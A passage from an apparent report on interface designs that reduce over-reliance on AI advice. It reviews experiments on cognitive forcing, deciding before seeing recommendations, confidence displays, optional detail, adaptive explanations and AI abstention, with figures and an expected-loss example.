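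Users also change. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, one group received good advice on each of eight financial decisions. In this group, people who considered themselves experts but answered wrongly at first took the AI's advice 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. The drop could be due to chance (p = .082), but it appeared within a session of about 15 minutes, and a test covering only a user's first few decisions would miss it.

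To keep track, the company can mix a few past cases with known answers into managers' ordinary work, with the managers' agreement and without letting any orders based on them go through. It can also follow up a random sample of real forecasts after the season. The sample should include both accepted and rejected forecasts, because a manager who accepted a bad forecast may never have reported a problem.

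### Asking people to decide first

The company could also change when managers see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. People had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 online workers in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

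The table compares the three forcing designs with two ordinary displays that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Agreed the system was complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

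Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time if they were forced to think, compared with 72% if they saw the advice immediately. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing people to think made them rely less on correct advice. They interpret such designs as changing the effort involved in a decision, because people can no longer avoid thinking.

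People found the forcing designs more complex but not harder to use. Those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead a company to pick the less safe display. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait. None of the three gave advice without an explanation.

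A newer experiment isolated the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to one of three groups. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. All the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. The AI recommended the wrong plan and reason in half of the scenarios.

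When the recommendation was wrong, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who decided before seeing it (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). If 40% of trainees who saw the recommendation first were right, about 56% of those who decided first would be. Both groups reviewed their answers before submitting them, so a second look can't explain the difference. When the recommendation was right, deciding first made no significant difference, but the interval is wide. If 80% of trainees who saw the recommendation first were right, the share among those who decided first could plausibly be as low as 71%.

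Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes more time. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who worked alone first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the analysis first took 631 seconds per case, and those who worked alone first took 688. When six physicians who hadn't always followed the instructions were excluded, the group that worked alone first took 723 seconds per case, 92 seconds longer than the other group (p = .016).

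The extra time brought no visible benefit in that trial. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored about as well as either group, so there was little bad advice to resist. Its second opinion also may not have been independent, because physicians who decided first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its analysis, although the researchers had told it to assess the case independently. A system that asks people to decide first should produce its advice before it receives their answer.

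Forcing designs can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* reports a study of 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

When people use AI agents, asking them a question about the agent's plan may work better than a delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, but users thought it was more helpful. Asking both questions seemed no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

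### Stating uncertainty

Reading a confidence figure takes a second or two, much less time than deciding before seeing the AI's advice. The evidence that it reduces misuse is mixed. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, one of the ordinary displays stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with that display than with the explanation alone.

Cohen and colleagues showed some students the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer. On visual puzzles, these students had the highest accuracy of any group (60.5%), but their lead over the other groups with AI advice could be due to chance. On logic questions, they followed fewer of the AI's right answers than students who saw only its answer (55.0% compared with 62.5%), but corrected more of its wrong ones (35.0% compared with 27.5%). Overall accuracy on these questions was about the same for both groups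 (47.0% compared with 48.5%).

The probabilities may have failed on logic questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A company can test for this before it shows users any probabilities. Of 100 answers that the software marks as 70% likely to be right, about 70 should be right. The probabilities also have to be lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

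Students' ratings of clarity also varied by task. They rated the probabilities clearer than the written explanations on the puzzles (4.42 compared with 3.50 out of 5), but rated the written explanations clearer on the logic questions (4.40 compared with 3.74).

A system can also use the AI's probabilities to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% these students achieved, if the system had automatically accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. The calculation reused the students' answers after the experiment, so the rule still needs testing on new people. The rule would also accept any wrong answer in which the AI was confident.

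### Detail on request and a choice of level

Putting the details behind a button saves time for people who don't need them. But people who do need them may not press it, as most of Theta's users never opened a source. To measure the effect, the company should give the button to a random group of managers and compare all of them, whether or not they press it, with the managers who don't have it. Comparing managers who press it with those who don't would be misleading, because those who press it may already have been suspicious of the forecast.

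A related option is to let users choose a level of detail at the start. In Hood's experiment (*The Devil You Don't Know*, 2023), 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted mistakes in texts with help from a simulated AI. A simple display gave only the AI's count. A detailed display showed statistics for six models, and users had to work out which model's count to use. Half of the participants could choose between the displays, and 68.1% of those who chose picked the simple one.

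Letting people choose their display, rather than assigning them one, nearly doubled the share who finished the task, from 45.2% to 88.7%. People who chose the simple display did about as well as those assigned the detailed one, but people assigned the simple one made more errors.

The accuracy result is less certain than it looks because more than half of the people without a choice dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually motivated. Having a choice did not change how closely people followed the AI. Hood suggests that it made them work harder on the task instead. The AI's counts varied randomly around the true number, and Hood did not score good and bad suggestions separately, so the experiment shows that choice can keep professionals engaged but not that it reduces misuse. Offering a choice requires little beyond the time users need to learn about both displays.

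### Explanations adapted to the user

People don't necessarily choose the explanation that helps them most. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, found no sign that people made better decisions with the format they preferred. Thirty people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with help from an assistant that was wrong about 30% of the time. The assistant explained its directions with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. When a direction was wrong, the explanation gave an irrelevant reason, such as the weather, and participants had learned to look for this.

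The researchers then built a system that chose the format for each person at each junction. It gave each format a probability:

probability = λ × preference + (1 − λ) × performance

"Preference" reflects which formats the person liked, and "performance" which ones led to fewer wrong turns. A model predicted where the person would go. If it predicted a correct turn, λ was high and the system favoured the format the person liked, but if it predicted a wrong turn, the system favoured the format that had led to the fewest wrong turns.

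In a second study, with 60 people, participants followed less wrong advice with this system than when the format was chosen at random (p = .03) or based only on their preferences (p = .02). But they did no better than when everyone got a sentence, the best single format in the first study. A designer who already knows the best format may gain nothing from adapting it, although the comparisons may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

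Adapting the format also requires a lot of information. The system knew the correct turn at every junction, and after each one it asked people whether they wanted more explanations of that kind. A forecasting company, by contrast, learns only months later whether an order was right. Help that adapts to a user's trust has the same problem, because it needs a reliable measure of that trust.

### Withholding advice

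An AI system can also abstain, giving no advice on some decisions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, from October 2026, tested how this affects people's use of later advice. The analysis covered 455 people, who made eight financial decisions. One group always got advice. For the other, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions.

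| | Always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: later advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: later advice accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else: mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on self-rated experts than on others, and the small fall among the others could be due to chance. The researchers think that experts tire of comparing each recommendation with their own judgment, and that a few decisions without advice give them a rest. In their analysis, lower burden accounts for only 2.3 points of the experts' increase, so most of the increase has another cause or reflects imprecise measurement.

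The advice in this experiment was always good, so accepting less of it was under-reliance. The experiment can't show whether the experts would also have accepted more bad advice. Abstaining at random also withheld good advice from people who could have used it, which is the main drawback of the approach.

A real system would withhold advice when it was unsure, and that could change which display is best. Suppose the invented AI that is right 90% of the time withholds advice on 100 of every 1,000 decisions, including 50 of its 100 mistakes. It then gives right advice 850 times and wrong advice 50 times, so the break-even loss ratio rises from 9 to 17. If following wrong advice carries a loss of 10, the expected loss on the advised decisions is 470 without the explanation and 417.5 with it, provided people treat the remaining advice as before. At those stakes, the explanation was no better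 than bare advice when the AI advised on every decision, but it is now worth showing because the AI withholds half of the mistakes that the explanation would have made more convincing.
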